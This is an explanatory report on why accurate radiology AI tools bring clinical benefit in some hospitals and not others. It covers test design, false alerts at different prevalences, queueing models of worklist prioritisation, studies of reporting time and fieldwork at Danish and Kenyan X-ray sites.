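# Why accurate medical AI helps in some hospitals and not in others: evidence from radiologists at work

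## How hospitals read scans, and how AI tools are tested

Radiology is the branch of medicine that uses images of the inside of the body, such as X-rays and CT scans (cross-sectional images built from many X-rays), to find disease and follow it over time. Radiologists are the doctors who interpret these images. Over the past decade, companies have begun to sell artificial intelligence (AI) software that does part of this work, and most medical AI is now for radiology. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, an August 2026 guide for radiologists, counts 1,164 radiology tools among the 1,524 AI tools that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 1 July.

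AI repeatedly matches or outperforms radiologists in laboratory experiments, yet researchers who study it in real departments find little or no clinical value. *It depends* (Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), a design study by computer scientists and radiologists in Denmark and Kenya, starts from this observation. Much of the explanation lies in the departments themselves, so it helps to know how one works.

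### One chest X-ray, from order to action

Suppose a seventy-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with a fever and a cough. The doctor suspects pneumonia and orders a chest X-ray, noting his symptoms on the request. A radiographer, the professional who takes the images, positions him against the detector. If he is too ill to stand, the radiographer brings a portable machine to his bed, which usually produces a worse image.

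The image goes to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), the software that stores the hospital's images and that radiologists use to choose and read them. There it joins the worklist, the list of examinations waiting for a report. Eventually a radiologist opens it, reads the request, compares the image with any earlier X-rays and looks for findings, which are visible signs that may matter medically, such as a nodule, a collapsed lung or, in this case, a white patch where the lung is infected. The radiologist then dictates a report. A senior colleague usually has to approve a junior radiologist's report before it goes out. The emergency doctor reads the report and decides what to do next, such as prescribe antibiotics, order a CT scan, admit the man to a ward or send him home.

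Reporting time is the time from taking the image to issuing the report, and often most of it is spent waiting. Reading time is the part the radiologist spends interpreting the image, perhaps a minute or two for a chest X-ray. Software that halves reading time will barely change reporting time if the image waits in a queue for five hours. Even a much faster report may not help a patient who needs antibiotics, because emergency doctors often look at the X-ray themselves and start treatment before the report arrives.

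### Where an AI tool can enter

The first step where AI can be used is ordering the worklist. In prioritisation, also called triage, the software analyses each new image as it reaches the hospital's systems and moves images with suspected findings up the list. One product on the European market, Annalise Enterprise CXR, looks for 124 chest X-ray findings for this purpose, according to the product table in *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024). Prioritisation can only shorten the wait for some patients by lengthening it for others, and it has no effect where there is no queue.

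When a radiologist opens an image, decision-support software might draw a box around a suspected nodule or show a score for how likely pneumonia is. Regulators and manufacturers distinguish computer-aided detection, which marks a place on the image, from computer-aided diagnosis, which assesses what is there, though many products do some of both.

Other tools work on the report. Some check it after the radiologist has finished, comparing the text with their own output and raising an alert if, for example, they detected a nodule that the report does not mention. Others write a draft, which the radiologist then corrects and signs. A product can also combine roles. For example, Zając and colleagues built a prototype that offered both prioritisation and decision support.

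In each of these roles a person still decides. *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection*, a December 2023 review of 21 products for finding broken bones, lists none that its maker intended to work without a human reader. The software's benefit therefore depends on a reader who may be tired, sceptical, very experienced or not experienced at all.

### What a laboratory test measures

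Most image-reading tools give each image a score, for example from 0 to 100. Someone must then choose a decision threshold, the score above which the software reports a finding. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 chest X-rays, 200 of them from patients with pneumonia. The prevalence, the share of examined patients who have the condition, is 20%. With the threshold at 50, the software flags 170 of the 200 pneumonia cases, so its sensitivity is 85%. It leaves unflagged 720 of the 800 X-rays from patients without pneumonia, so its specificity is 90%.

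If somebody now lowers the threshold to 30, the software catches 190 of the 200, a sensitivity of 95%, but it also flags 200 healthy people, up from 80, and specificity drops to 75%. The lower threshold reduces missed cases and increases false alarms without making the software itself better or worse. Which threshold is right depends on how much harm a missed case does in a given clinic and who has to deal with the false alarms.

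Researchers often use the area under the curve because it is a single number that does not depend on the threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area beneath it is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The area is a fair way to compare two tools, but a hospital runs a tool at only one threshold. The area also doesn't account for prevalence, which matters a great deal to the person receiving the alerts because the share of flagged cases that really have the condition (the positive predictive value) falls as the disease gets rarer.

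*Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* (2022) describes two common ways to obtain such numbers before a tool goes on sale. In a standalone test, researchers run the software by itself on past cases. In a reader study, doctors read a fixed set of cases, often once with the AI and once without, and the researchers compare the results. A standalone test is cheaper because nobody has to recruit doctors, but it cannot show what happens when a doctor sees the output.

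Both designs need a reference answer, which is a verdict on each case that is treated as correct. The narrative review *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026) explains that this answer can come from a biopsy, a panel of experts, a diagnosis code or the original radiologist's report. These sources are not equally trustworthy. If the reference is the original report, software that agrees with it has partly learned how one hospital writes reports.

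Reader studies also differ from hospital work in their mix of cases and their working conditions. When a condition affects one patient in 200, a random sample would have to include 20,000 images to yield 100 cases, so researchers usually add diseased cases until there are enough to measure. The doctors in the study then see far more disease than they would in normal work. They often have no patient history or earlier images. Nobody is phoning them or waiting for an answer, and a mistake harms no one. It is hard to say in general whether these conditions favour the doctors or the software, because the doctors lose information they normally rely on but gain quiet and time.

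Researchers have nevertheless tested most radiology AI this way. *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022) covers 535 papers on deep learning in radiology from 2015 to 2019, and 98% of them were retrospective, meaning they used past cases. In a prospective test, researchers instead decide on the plan first and then follow patients as they come in.

*AI-Based CXR First Reading* (2023) tested one chest X-ray tool both on past cases and prospectively. On past cases its area under the curve was 0.94, with no statistically significant difference from the average human reader. In the prospective evaluation, on 4,752 examinations, it was 0.84. At the threshold that gave the best sum of sensitivity and specificity, the tool had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 81%, compared with 86% and 92% for the radiologists doing the work. Some of the drop may be an artefact, because the first estimate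 was imprecise (its confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 1.0) and the reference answer in the prospective part came from reports by a single radiologist. Either way, a hospital that relied on the 0.94 would have expected better results than the prospective evaluation found.

Laboratory accuracy can still be real. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI* reported that four of seven tools for finding lung nodules on X-rays did better than human readers in an independent comparison of products already on sale in Europe.

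### The Microsoft study of simulated cases

Outside radiology, Microsoft ran a laboratory test of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. The study appeared in *Science* in October 2026 and is the work behind Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time, against 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials and roughly 22% for those who could not. The gap was smaller on more typical emergency cases, at 80.3% against 46.8% (Yildirim, *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good*, 2026).

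The test is much closer to medical practice than a set of still images. *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, gives the system under test a short case summary that does not reveal the diagnosis. The system then asks questions and orders tests, one turn at a time, and a second program, the gatekeeper, answers from the full text of the case. When the system settles on a diagnosis, a third program grades it from 1 to 5 against the published answer, and a 4 or a 5 counts as correct. The researchers also add up the estimated cost of the tests ordered. MAI-DxO was more accurate than the physicians, and the estimated cost of its tests was lower.

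It is still a laboratory test. The cases are past cases, and those from the journal were chosen because they baffled people. If the system orders a test that the real doctors never did, the gatekeeper generates a realistic, fictional result. The physicians were generalists working alone, and the researchers expect a smaller gap against specialists. Microsoft plans a hospital study in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The 83% score is a real achievement in diagnosis, but it doesn't show whether a particular hospital's patients would get a correct diagnosis sooner, or whether that would improve their outcomes.

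### Clinical usefulness

Accuracy is one part of what Zając and colleagues call clinical usefulness. They define it as arising from the interaction of real-world performance, clinical efficacy, local applicability and acceptance by the people who use the tool. They tie all four to a specific place and specific users, so by their definition a tool can't be called useful in general.

Real-world performance is accuracy on the patients and machines a hospital has. A tool that performs poorly misses disease and also raises false alarms that staff spend time sorting out. Clinical efficacy means that patients benefit. Zając and colleagues cite Lehman and colleagues (2015), who evaluated computer-aided detection in mammography and found no established benefit to the women screened, even though the software was part of the service. Acceptance matters because a tool has no effect if radiologists ignore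 it.

Local applicability, meaning whether the tool fits the work of a given place, is the least developed part of the definition. Zając and colleagues discuss the other three parts at length, using earlier research, and mostly treat this one as a condition on the rest. They also draw on their own fieldwork here, describing ten "dependencies", which are features of the local setting that affect whether a tool helps, such as the type of clinic and the seniority of the person reading the scan.

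### The evidence behind products on sale

A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI tool would like evidence on all four parts, but the evidence it can find, if any, is mostly about accuracy. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, examined 100 radiology AI products with a CE mark, the certification that allows a device to be sold in the European market. They found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy for 64 of them.

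Some of the same researchers later repeated the exercise in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025), which covered 173 products and the literature up to March 2023. They sorted the studies with a six-level scale adapted from one that Fryback and Thornbury proposed in 1991.

| Level | What a study at this level shows | Typical measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software works technically, or could work in a clinic | Reproducibility, error rate |
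| 2 | The software is accurate by itself | Sensitivity, specificity, area under the curve |
| 3 | It adds something to the diagnosis | Radiologists' performance with and without AI |
| 4 | It changes what doctors do | Treatment, follow-up examinations |
| 5 | Patients fare better | Quality of life, illness, survival |
| 6 | Society gains | Costs, cost per year of healthy life |

Between the two reviews, the share of products with at least one peer-reviewed paper rose from 36% to 66%. Among the 85 products that appeared in both, it rose from 39% to 81%. The share with any evidence at level 3 or above rose from 18% to 31%.

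A product can count toward that 31% without any doctor having used it on a waiting patient, because level 3 includes reader studies. The share of papers reaching level 3 or above had hardly changed, from 22% before to about 24% among the newer papers. Only 16% of the newer papers were prospective, and fewer than half were independent of the company selling the product.

Antonissen and colleagues point to large breast-screening studies that appeared after their March 2023 cut-off. For lung nodules on CT, a newer review, *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (2026), covers literature up to January 2025. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Can CE-marked AI software support lung cancer screening?*, the review concludes that high-level clinical evidence remains limited.

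Many sources, including the 2026 narrative review mentioned above, say that 5% of radiology AI devices in the United States were tested prospectively. The figure comes from a 2025 paper by Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* reviewed the public summaries for devices that the FDA had authorised up to June 2024 and found documents for 717 radiology devices. Companies had tested 33 of these prospectively (5%) and 56 with a human in the loop (8%), meaning that a person used the device during the test. The paper also reports "clinical testing" for 208 devices (29%), but only 15 devices had testing that was both clinical and prospective, so the 29% is not the share tried on incoming patients.

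The rules explain much of this. Of the 950 AI devices in the analysis, 97% reached the market through a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. That route does not require independent clinical data. Sivakumar and colleagues caution that the summaries vary in completeness and may leave out tests that companies carried out, so the true share is probably somewhat above 5%. It would have to be several times higher for prospective testing to be the norm.

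## False alarms, queues and reading time in numbers

Even when a prospective test has reliably measured an AI tool's sensitivity and specificity, how useful the tool would be to a hospital also depends on how many of its patients are ill, how long images wait before a radiologist opens them, and how long each reading takes. Simple arithmetic can estimate much of the effect of these quantities, and researchers have measured some of them in real departments.

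### The same tool at two sites

Suppose a hospital and a check-up clinic each produce 100 chest X-rays a day and use the same tool, which has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The condition it looks for is present in 30% of the hospital's patients and 1% of the clinic's.

At the hospital, 30 patients a day have the condition and the tool flags 27 of them. It also flags 7 of the 70 healthy patients, so 27 of 34 alerts are right, a positive predictive value of 79%. At the clinic, one patient a day has the condition. The tool flags an average of 0.9 true cases a day and 9.9 of the 99 healthy patients, a positive predictive value of 8%. Clinic staff will find that about 92% of alerts are false, although the tool is as accurate there as at the hospital.

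Most true alerts point to disease that the radiologist would have found anyway. Suppose readers miss 10% of cases, and the tool does just as well on those cases as on the rest. The hospital's readers miss three cases a day. Each day the tool catches 2.7 of these and raises 7 false alerts, or between two and three for each extra case found. The clinic's readers miss one case every ten days, so the tool finds one extra case about every 11 days and raises about 110 false alerts in that time.

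An alert is less likely to be right when the radiologist has already looked at the image and seen nothing. If readers never raise false alarms themselves, 28% of such alerts are right at the hospital and 0.9% at the clinic. A clinic radiologist who overruled all of them would be correct more than 99% of the time but would get no benefit from the tool.

Assuming independence favors the tool, because a very faint nodule is hard for both people and software to detect. If the tool catches only half of what the readers miss, the clinic waits 20 days for each extra case and sorts through about 200 false alerts to find it. The clinic could reduce false alerts by raising the decision threshold. If that lowered sensitivity to 80% and raised specificity to 98%, the clinic would find an extra case every 12 or 13 days, with only about 25 false alerts per extra case.

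Case mix varies this much in practice, even within one organisation. *Routine Usage of AI-based Chest X-ray Reading Support* (Ridder, Preuhs and colleagues, 2022) describes a Siemens Healthineers tool installed at ten connected hospitals and practices in Germany. The tool checks for five findings, and in one month it analysed about 1,400 frontal chest X-rays. The share of images with at least one finding ranged from 22% at one institution to 53% at another. Local radiologists thought the figures realistic and attributed the spread to differences in patients, since some sites treat outpatients and others are hospitals.

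These are images that the software flagged, not patients with confirmed disease. Two of the four authors work for the manufacturer. If the tool had a sensitivity and specificity of 90% everywhere, flagged shares of 22% and 53% would correspond to prevalences of about 15% and 54%, and positive predictive values of about 61% and 91%. The study had no reference answer, so nobody can check these estimates. It also left out X-rays from portable machines, which hospitals use for their sickest patients.

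In interviews, the radiologists leaned slightly towards wanting reliable negative results and the other doctors towards wanting reliable positive ones, so no single threshold is best for both groups.

### One radiologist and a queue

In prioritisation, a false alert does much less harm, because its only effect is that a radiologist reads a healthy patient's X-ray too early. We can use a standard model to see how the benefit depends on the queue.

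Let 1/m be the mean reading time and let the load, r, be the share of the time that the radiologist is busy. With 3-minute readings, six new images an hour make a load of 30%, and 19 an hour make a load of 95%. A new image first has to wait for the image already on the screen. There is one with probability r, and on average it needs another 1/m minutes, which gives r/m. (The average remaining time is a full 1/m because the model uses an exponential distribution, in which the time already spent on an image says nothing about how much is left.) Then the radiologist has to read everything ahead in the queue. If the average wait is W, about rmW images are waiting at any moment, and reading them takes rW minutes. So W = r/m + rW, and therefore

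W = (r/m) / (1 − r).

Now let the software flag a share p of the images and move them to the front. A flagged image waits for the image on the screen and for other flagged images, but for nothing else. The same reasoning gives

W(flagged) = (r/m) / (1 − pr).

Unflagged images wait W / (1 − pr), which is always longer than before. With 3-minute readings and one image in ten flagged, the average waits in minutes are:

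| Load | First come, first served | Flagged | Unflagged | Saved by a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 12.0 | 2.6 | 13.0 | 9.4 |
| 95% | 57.0 | 3.1 | 63.0 | 53.9 |

The same software shortens the wait for the patients it prioritizes by about 20 seconds in a quiet department and by most of an hour in one that can barely keep up. It doesn't give radiologists more reading time, so the average wait across all patients at 95% load is still 57 minutes.

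Positive predictive value hardly matters when a tool is used to order the worklist. With the 90% tool and a load of 95%, the average wait for sick patients, including those the tool misses, falls by about 48 minutes at the clinic described above and 45 at the hospital. So a tool that is close to useless as a second reader at the clinic could be valuable there for ordering the worklist, provided that the clinic had a queue. However, the sick patients whom the tool misses wait longer than before. At the hospital, where it flags a third of all images, they wait 84 minutes instead of 57.

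The simplified model assumes one radiologist who does nothing but read, finishing each image before taking the next in the order given. Images arrive at random, at the same average rate day and night. Flagged and unflagged images take equally long to read, the software gives its answer instantly, and the queue has run long enough for its averages to settle. The assumption that perhaps most overstates the software's benefit is that the hospital would otherwise read images strictly in order of arrival. Most departments already read emergency requests first, so a flag does little for a patient whom a doctor has already marked as urgent.

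### The FDA's queueing analyses

Researchers at the FDA have developed this kind of model furthest. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) adds a second radiologist, emergency cases that interrupt all other readings, and different reading times for diseased and healthy patients. The radiologist stops reading an unflagged image as soon as a flagged one arrives and goes back to it later. With one radiologist, 10-minute readings, 10% prevalence, a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%, the software saves diseased patients only a few minutes at a load of 30%. At a load of 80% it saves them 36 minutes, according to the paper's summary plot, which agrees with the formulas. The text gives "about an hour", but this must be a slip, since the average wait without the software would be only 40 minutes. Prevalence made little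 difference, and a second radiologist reduced the benefit.

The researchers also estimate how much disability after a stroke the saved minutes would prevent, using published data on how much earlier treatment helps. The estimate assumes that the stroke team waits for the report before starting treatment.

Departments now often run several such tools at once, and the FDA has cleared more than 87 of them. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to multiple tools. With a single tool and equal reading times, its equations for a radiologist who finishes the current image before turning to a flagged one reduce to those above. The paper focuses mainly on urgent patients whose condition no tool looks for. In one simulation, software flags blocked brain arteries, but no tool flags subdural haemorrhage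 (bleeding between the brain and the skull). Readings take 30 minutes and the load is 80%. At the threshold that helps the blocked-artery patients most, patients with bleeds wait up to about 15 minutes longer than they would without AI. With a much lower threshold and many more false alerts, their delay grows to about 50 minutes. In large enough numbers, false alerts can therefore harm patients with other emergencies by delaying their readings.

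The FDA offers the simulation as free software. According to its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, the software is meant for developers and for clinicians who want to run it with their own department's figures before buying an AI product.

### Lung clots in Chicago

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared the model with real reporting times at the University of Chicago. The tool, made by Aidoc, flags CT scans that may show a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. Its sensitivity is 90.6% and its specificity 89.9%, almost the same as those of the imaginary tool above. Using 11,252 scans from before and after the tool's introduction, the researchers measured how long patients with a clot had waited for a first report.

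During working hours the average fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes, a drop of 22 minutes (95% confidence interval 6 to 39). On nights, weekends and holidays it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model had predicted drops of 30 minutes during working hours and 2 minutes at other times.

The radiologists' load explains the difference. They also read many other scans, which took an average of about 6 minutes each. During working hours a new examination arrived every 2.2 minutes, a load of about 95% for three radiologists. At other times one arrived every 3.2 minutes and the load was about 64%. In the model, having one fewer radiologist at night would have raised the time saved by the software to almost an hour, while adding a fourth during working hours would have cut it to nearly zero. Every patient would still be better off with the extra radiologist.

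This is the best direct test of the queue model so far, though the data's agreement with the model is less impressive than it looks. Timestamps don't record how many radiologists were available. The department said three or four, but the model's prediction for working hours fits the data only with three. The researchers also discarded 5,327 scans, about a third of the original set, because staff had entered a scan time later than the report time. The period with AI ran from about the end of 2019 to April 2022, so it includes the pandemic. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of such events from those of the software, which is why the randomised trial of chest X-ray prioritisation in England is so useful.

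The model helps explain some results that look contradictory. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues cite a Swiss hospital where the time saved for lung clots was 7 minutes and not statistically significant, and an American one where it was 12 minutes and significant. They also cite work by Topff and colleagues on clots found by accident on scans ordered for another reason. In that study, the median reporting time fell from 7,772 minutes, more than five days, to 148 minutes. Nobody had been in a hurry to read those scans, so there was a lot of waiting time to cut. But a later study of accidentally found clots, by Savage and colleagues, found no significant change.

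### Brain bleeds on head CT

Bleeding inside the skull is the other common target of prioritisation software. Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, reviewed 48 studies of AI in routine clinical use. Six of them timed how long scans with a suspected bleed waited for a reader or a report (first authors Arbabshirani, Ginat, O'Neill, Davis, Seyam and Zia).

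| Study | What the researchers timed | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginat, outpatients | Mean wait | 11 h 14 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Arbabshirani | Median time to interpretation | 8 h 32 min | 19 min |
| Ginat, inpatients | Mean wait | 6 h 30 min | 5 h 52 min |
| Ginat, emergency patients | Mean wait | 1 h 25 min | 1 h 12 min |
| Zia | Mean reporting time | 1 h 7 min | 1 h 20 min |
| Davis | Mean reporting time | 1 h 4 min | 53 min |
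| Seyam | Mean reporting time | 1 h 0 min | 1 h 3 min |
| O'Neill | Median wait | 16 min | 12 min |

Ginat's study is close to a natural experiment because it compares three kinds of patient at one hospital using one tool. Outpatient scans, which had waited all day, were read ten hours sooner. Emergency scans, which the department already read early, were read 13 minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant. Inpatient scans were read only 38 minutes sooner despite a long wait, so the length of the queue doesn't fully explain the gains.

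When Wenderott and colleagues pooled the studies by Davis, Seyam and Zia, they found no evidence that the software saved time. The average difference was 0.03 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.50 to 0.56, so a moderate benefit and a moderate harm are both plausible. Before AI, the average report took about an hour in all three hospitals. The reviewers could not include the studies with waits of many hours, because those measured something slightly different, so the pooled result is weak evidence about the places where prioritisation ought to help most. Zia's study also seems poorly suited to this comparison because, according to the review's table, its radiologists used the tool as a second reader, after their own reading, which can add time.

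The individual studies are also weak. Of the 45 non-randomised studies in the review, the reviewers judged only one to have a low risk of bias, and more than half of all 48 studies had an actual or potential conflict of interest. Twenty-two of the 33 studies that measured time reported a reduction, but these problems make that count less reliable.

### Time spent reading

The other two meta-analyses in the review looked at how long the task took. One pooled four studies of radiologists reading CT scans with AI, and the other pooled five studies of colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel). Neither found a significant difference in time, and the CT results varied so much that their average means very little. Reading time fell by 22% in one CT study and rose by 11% in another, because radiologists in the second study looked at the AI output only after finishing their own reading.

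A much larger study appeared in *Radiology* in September 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *AI cuts chest CT reporting time*, researchers at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam compared 39,323 chest CT examinations from a year before and a year after the hospital introduced Veye Lung Nodules, a tool now owned by DeepHealth. The median reporting time, as the study calls it, fell 14.6%, from 21.3 to 18.2 minutes. The researchers measured it from when a radiologist opened the scan, so it is closer to reading time and includes interruptions. Saving three minutes on each of 20,000 scans a year comes to about 1,000 hours, which fits the researchers' estimate of half a full-time radiologist.

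The change in reading time varied widely around the average. Hall (2026), in *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time*, reports that chest specialists became 25% faster and general radiologists 2.6% faster. Readings of emergency scans became 7% slower. The researchers suggest that the tool helps most where finding and measuring nodules is the main task, and the savings for patients referred by lung and cancer specialists fit that explanation. The biggest saving, nearly 12 minutes, fits it less well. It came on scans synchronised with the heartbeat, which doctors usually order to look at the heart or the aorta. A nodule tool seems unlikely to make such scans 41% faster to read, and something else may have changed between the two years. The study had no comparison group that went without AI in the second year, and the researchers did not check whether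 the faster reports were as accurate. Neither news report names a funder.

A trial with a comparison group did not find that AI saved time. Radiology Business' *New real-world evidence supports the use of AI in lung cancer screening* reports that the trial covered 911 people having low-dose CT to screen for lung cancer. Radiologists took on average 15 seconds longer with AI than without it, which was not a significant difference. They found more nodules with AI and recommended twice as much follow-up imaging. Whether that is good for patients depends on how many of the extra nodules matter. AuntMinnie's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time*, which appears to cover the same trial, quotes the team at Seoul National University as saying that saving time would probably require better integration with older hospital systems.

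Small changes in reading time can have a large effect on how long images wait in the queue. For the radiologist with 3-minute readings and a load of 95%, making readings 10% shorter cuts the load to 85.5% and the average wait from 57 minutes to 16, for everyone and without any reordering. If the software flags one image in ten and the radiologist spends an extra minute on each, the load rises to 98% and the average wait nearly triples when images are read in order of arrival. With prioritisation, flagged images would still wait less than four minutes, but the others would wait more than three hours. No real department would let a queue settle at that level, because people would stay late or call a colleague. But the extra reading time would still slow the work, as Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, describes in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*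 (2026). He says detection and triage algorithms "can slow radiology down" because someone has to work out which detections are false.

### A survey of teleradiologists

Radiologists who work with brain-bleed alerts every day report much the same. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) is a survey of 65 radiologists in a US teleradiology network, who read scans remotely for hospitals elsewhere. They used Avicenna.ai's CINA software, which marks suspected bleeds on head CT scans.

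Only 12 of the 65 respondents thought false alerts were rare enough to be acceptable, and 7 said the tool had shortened their readings. A third agreed that the extra time spent on false alerts outweighed the benefits, including just over half of the brain imaging specialists and about a quarter of the others. In free comments, respondents blamed many false alerts on harmless calcium deposits and image artefacts.

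Only 21 of the 65 agreed that the FDA-cleared tool correctly identifies most bleeds. Low predictive value may partly explain this. Mastrianni and colleagues found that FDA-cleared brain-bleed tools have an average sensitivity of 93.6% and specificity of 93.4%. If 5% of head CTs show a bleed, a tool with those figures raises about 4.7 true and 6.3 false alerts per 100 scans, so more than half its alerts are wrong.

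Half the radiologists trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only two of the 65 trusted it when it disagreed. An alert improves diagnosis only when it flags a bleed the radiologist missed, so radiologists who dismiss every disagreement lose that benefit. Where bleeds are rare, though, they will usually be right to dismiss an alert they disagree with. Still, 23 respondents said the tool made them less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift, and 19 would recommend keeping it. The survey recorded opinions, so it can't show how many bleeds the tool helped radiologists find.

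Seven comments were complaints that the AI result was missing or late. Fast departments are especially prone to this problem. In the Swiss lung-clot study, which found no significant time saving, the software took 12.6 minutes per scan. In a department with 3-minute readings and a load of 80%, the average image reaches the radiologist sooner than that.

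## Chest X-ray work observed at nine sites in Denmark and Kenya

The queue model assumes that a radiologist works through one list in a known order. To see how radiologists work in practice, Zając, Andersen and colleagues (2025) spent 67 hours at four sites in Denmark and five in Kenya for *Towards Clinically Useful AI*. They sat behind 18 radiologists and 4 radiographers as they handled chest X-rays, and asked how AI could help.

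The fieldwork was part of AI4XRAY, a project to build a chest X-ray tool for both countries. The partners were the University of Copenhagen, Rigshospitalet (Denmark's biggest hospital) and Unumed, a Copenhagen company that sells hospital software, mainly in Kenya and Indonesia. Kenya was included because Unumed does business there.

A Kenyan radiologist serves more than twenty times as many people as a Danish one, on both older and newer figures. Zając and colleagues give about 12,000 people per radiologist in Denmark and 265,000 in Kenya. Newer sources give fewer people per radiologist in both countries. Kenya has 248 registered radiologists, or one for every 215,000 people, according to AuntMinnie's *ISMRM*, a conference report from May 2026. AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. radiologist staffing lags EU peers, RCR census shows* gives Denmark 15.8 radiologists per 100,000 people, or one for every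 6,300, though countries differ in whom they count.

### How the researchers worked

The visits ran from April 2021 to February 2023, and the researchers spent between 30 minutes and 16 hours with each participant. They stayed quiet until a participant seemed ready to talk, usually between two X-rays, and then asked questions like "Can you imagine how AI could help you right now?"

Zając (2024) calls this "grounded envisioning" in *It Takes a Village to Raise Clinical AI*, a doctoral thesis on the same project. The idea is that a wish voiced while someone is dealing with a problem is more likely to reflect a real need than one voiced in a meeting. Most of the radiologists had also already tried AI tools and had few illusions about them, which kept their wishes close to what was feasible. The weakness is that the question presents AI as the remedy, when several of the problems below could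 be solved without it, for example by connecting two computer systems.

The researchers recorded 15 participants but had only handwritten notes for the seven radiologists at the Danish specialised hospital. The first author marked every passage about working practice, X-rays or AI, and three of the authors then grouped the passages into themes in weekly meetings over two months. They identified five problems and paired each with a kind of AI support that radiologists had imagined. They also drew diagrams of how an X-ray travels through each site and merged similar ones. Eight medical co-authors, all from hospitals or clinics in the study, checked the diagrams.

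### Site type and country

The researchers found that sites of the same type in different countries worked more alike than different types of site in the same country, though they had expected stark differences between the countries. The clearest example is how the sites organised their worklists.

| Type of site | Country | Radiologists employed | Worklists | Radiologists in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
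| Specialised hospital | Denmark | Over 100 | By medical specialty | 7 |
| Specialised hospital | Kenya | Under 20 | By medical specialty | 1 |
| General hospital | Denmark | Under 20 | By type of image | 1 |
| General hospital | Denmark | Under 5 | By type of image | 2 |
| General hospital | Kenya | 10 | By type of image | 3 |
| General hospital | Kenya | Under 5 | Single list | 1 |
| General hospital | Kenya | 1 | Single list | 1 |
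| Imaging clinic | Denmark | Under 5 | Single list | 1 |
| Imaging clinic | Kenya | 1 | Single list | 1 |

A specialty list holds all the X-rays, CT scans and other images from one field, such as heart medicine or infectious diseases, so the radiologist sees similar patients. Where hospitals sort by type of image, one radiologist might read X-rays from every ward on Monday and CT scans on Tuesday. The smallest sites put everything in one list. Zając and colleagues suggest that the similarities across countries come from comparable medical training and dependence on the same technology.

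The finding is plausible, but it is a judgement, because nobody scored how similar any two sites were. The comparison of specialised hospitals relies on one Kenyan radiologist, and the comparison of imaging clinics on one radiologist from each country. Zając's thesis contains an earlier version of the paper, from the same fieldwork, with one workflow diagram for all nine sites. The published version has three, so the contrast between types depends partly on how finely one divides the workflows. Type also doesn't explain all the differences in the table, since the general hospitals differ among themselves.

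One clear difference between the countries was how sites received referrals (the ordering doctors' requests). Four of the five Kenyan sites received them on paper. Radiographers scanned them or entered them in the PACS, or somebody carried them to the radiologist. An AI tool that uses the referral text would be harder to install at those four sites than at the Danish ones.

The Kenyan sites are also not typical of Kenya. Zając's thesis lists them as the Aga Khan University Hospital, The Nairobi Hospital, two church-run hospitals and a private imaging company. None is a public hospital. Gathuru, Elias and Pitcher (2021), in *Analysis of registered radiological equipment in Kenya*, counted 78 general X-ray units per million people in Nairobi, where at least four of the five sites are. The figure was 24.5 nationally and 7.2 in the North Eastern region. Nearly three quarters of Kenyans live in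 rural areas, where most of the nearest health facilities have no X-ray machine. The Danish and Kenyan sites might have looked much less alike if the researchers had gone to a rural public hospital. They found the sites by email and through their collaborators' professional contacts, which probably favoured well-connected places.

### Selecting the next X-ray

Radiologists at all nine sites began by opening the PACS, where the X-rays from the previous evening and night were waiting. At five sites (four general hospitals and the Kenyan imaging clinic), there were often as many new chest X-rays as the radiologists could report in a day, or more. One radiologist at a Danish general hospital dreamed of opening the list and finding ten examinations, but there were always about 50 or more. Denmark is short of radiologists in many places, according to the Danish Health Authority's review of medical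 imaging, *Billeddiagnostiske undersøgelser* (2026).

The largest backlog was 500 X-rays, at the Kenyan general hospital with ten radiologists. At three minutes each, that is 25 hours of reading. The department head did not find this alarming, but suggested that AI could sort the backlog. X-rays without suspected findings would go to junior radiologists and the rest to senior ones. The sorting would stop once the backlog was down to a reasonable size, because junior radiologists who saw only normal X-rays would not learn much.

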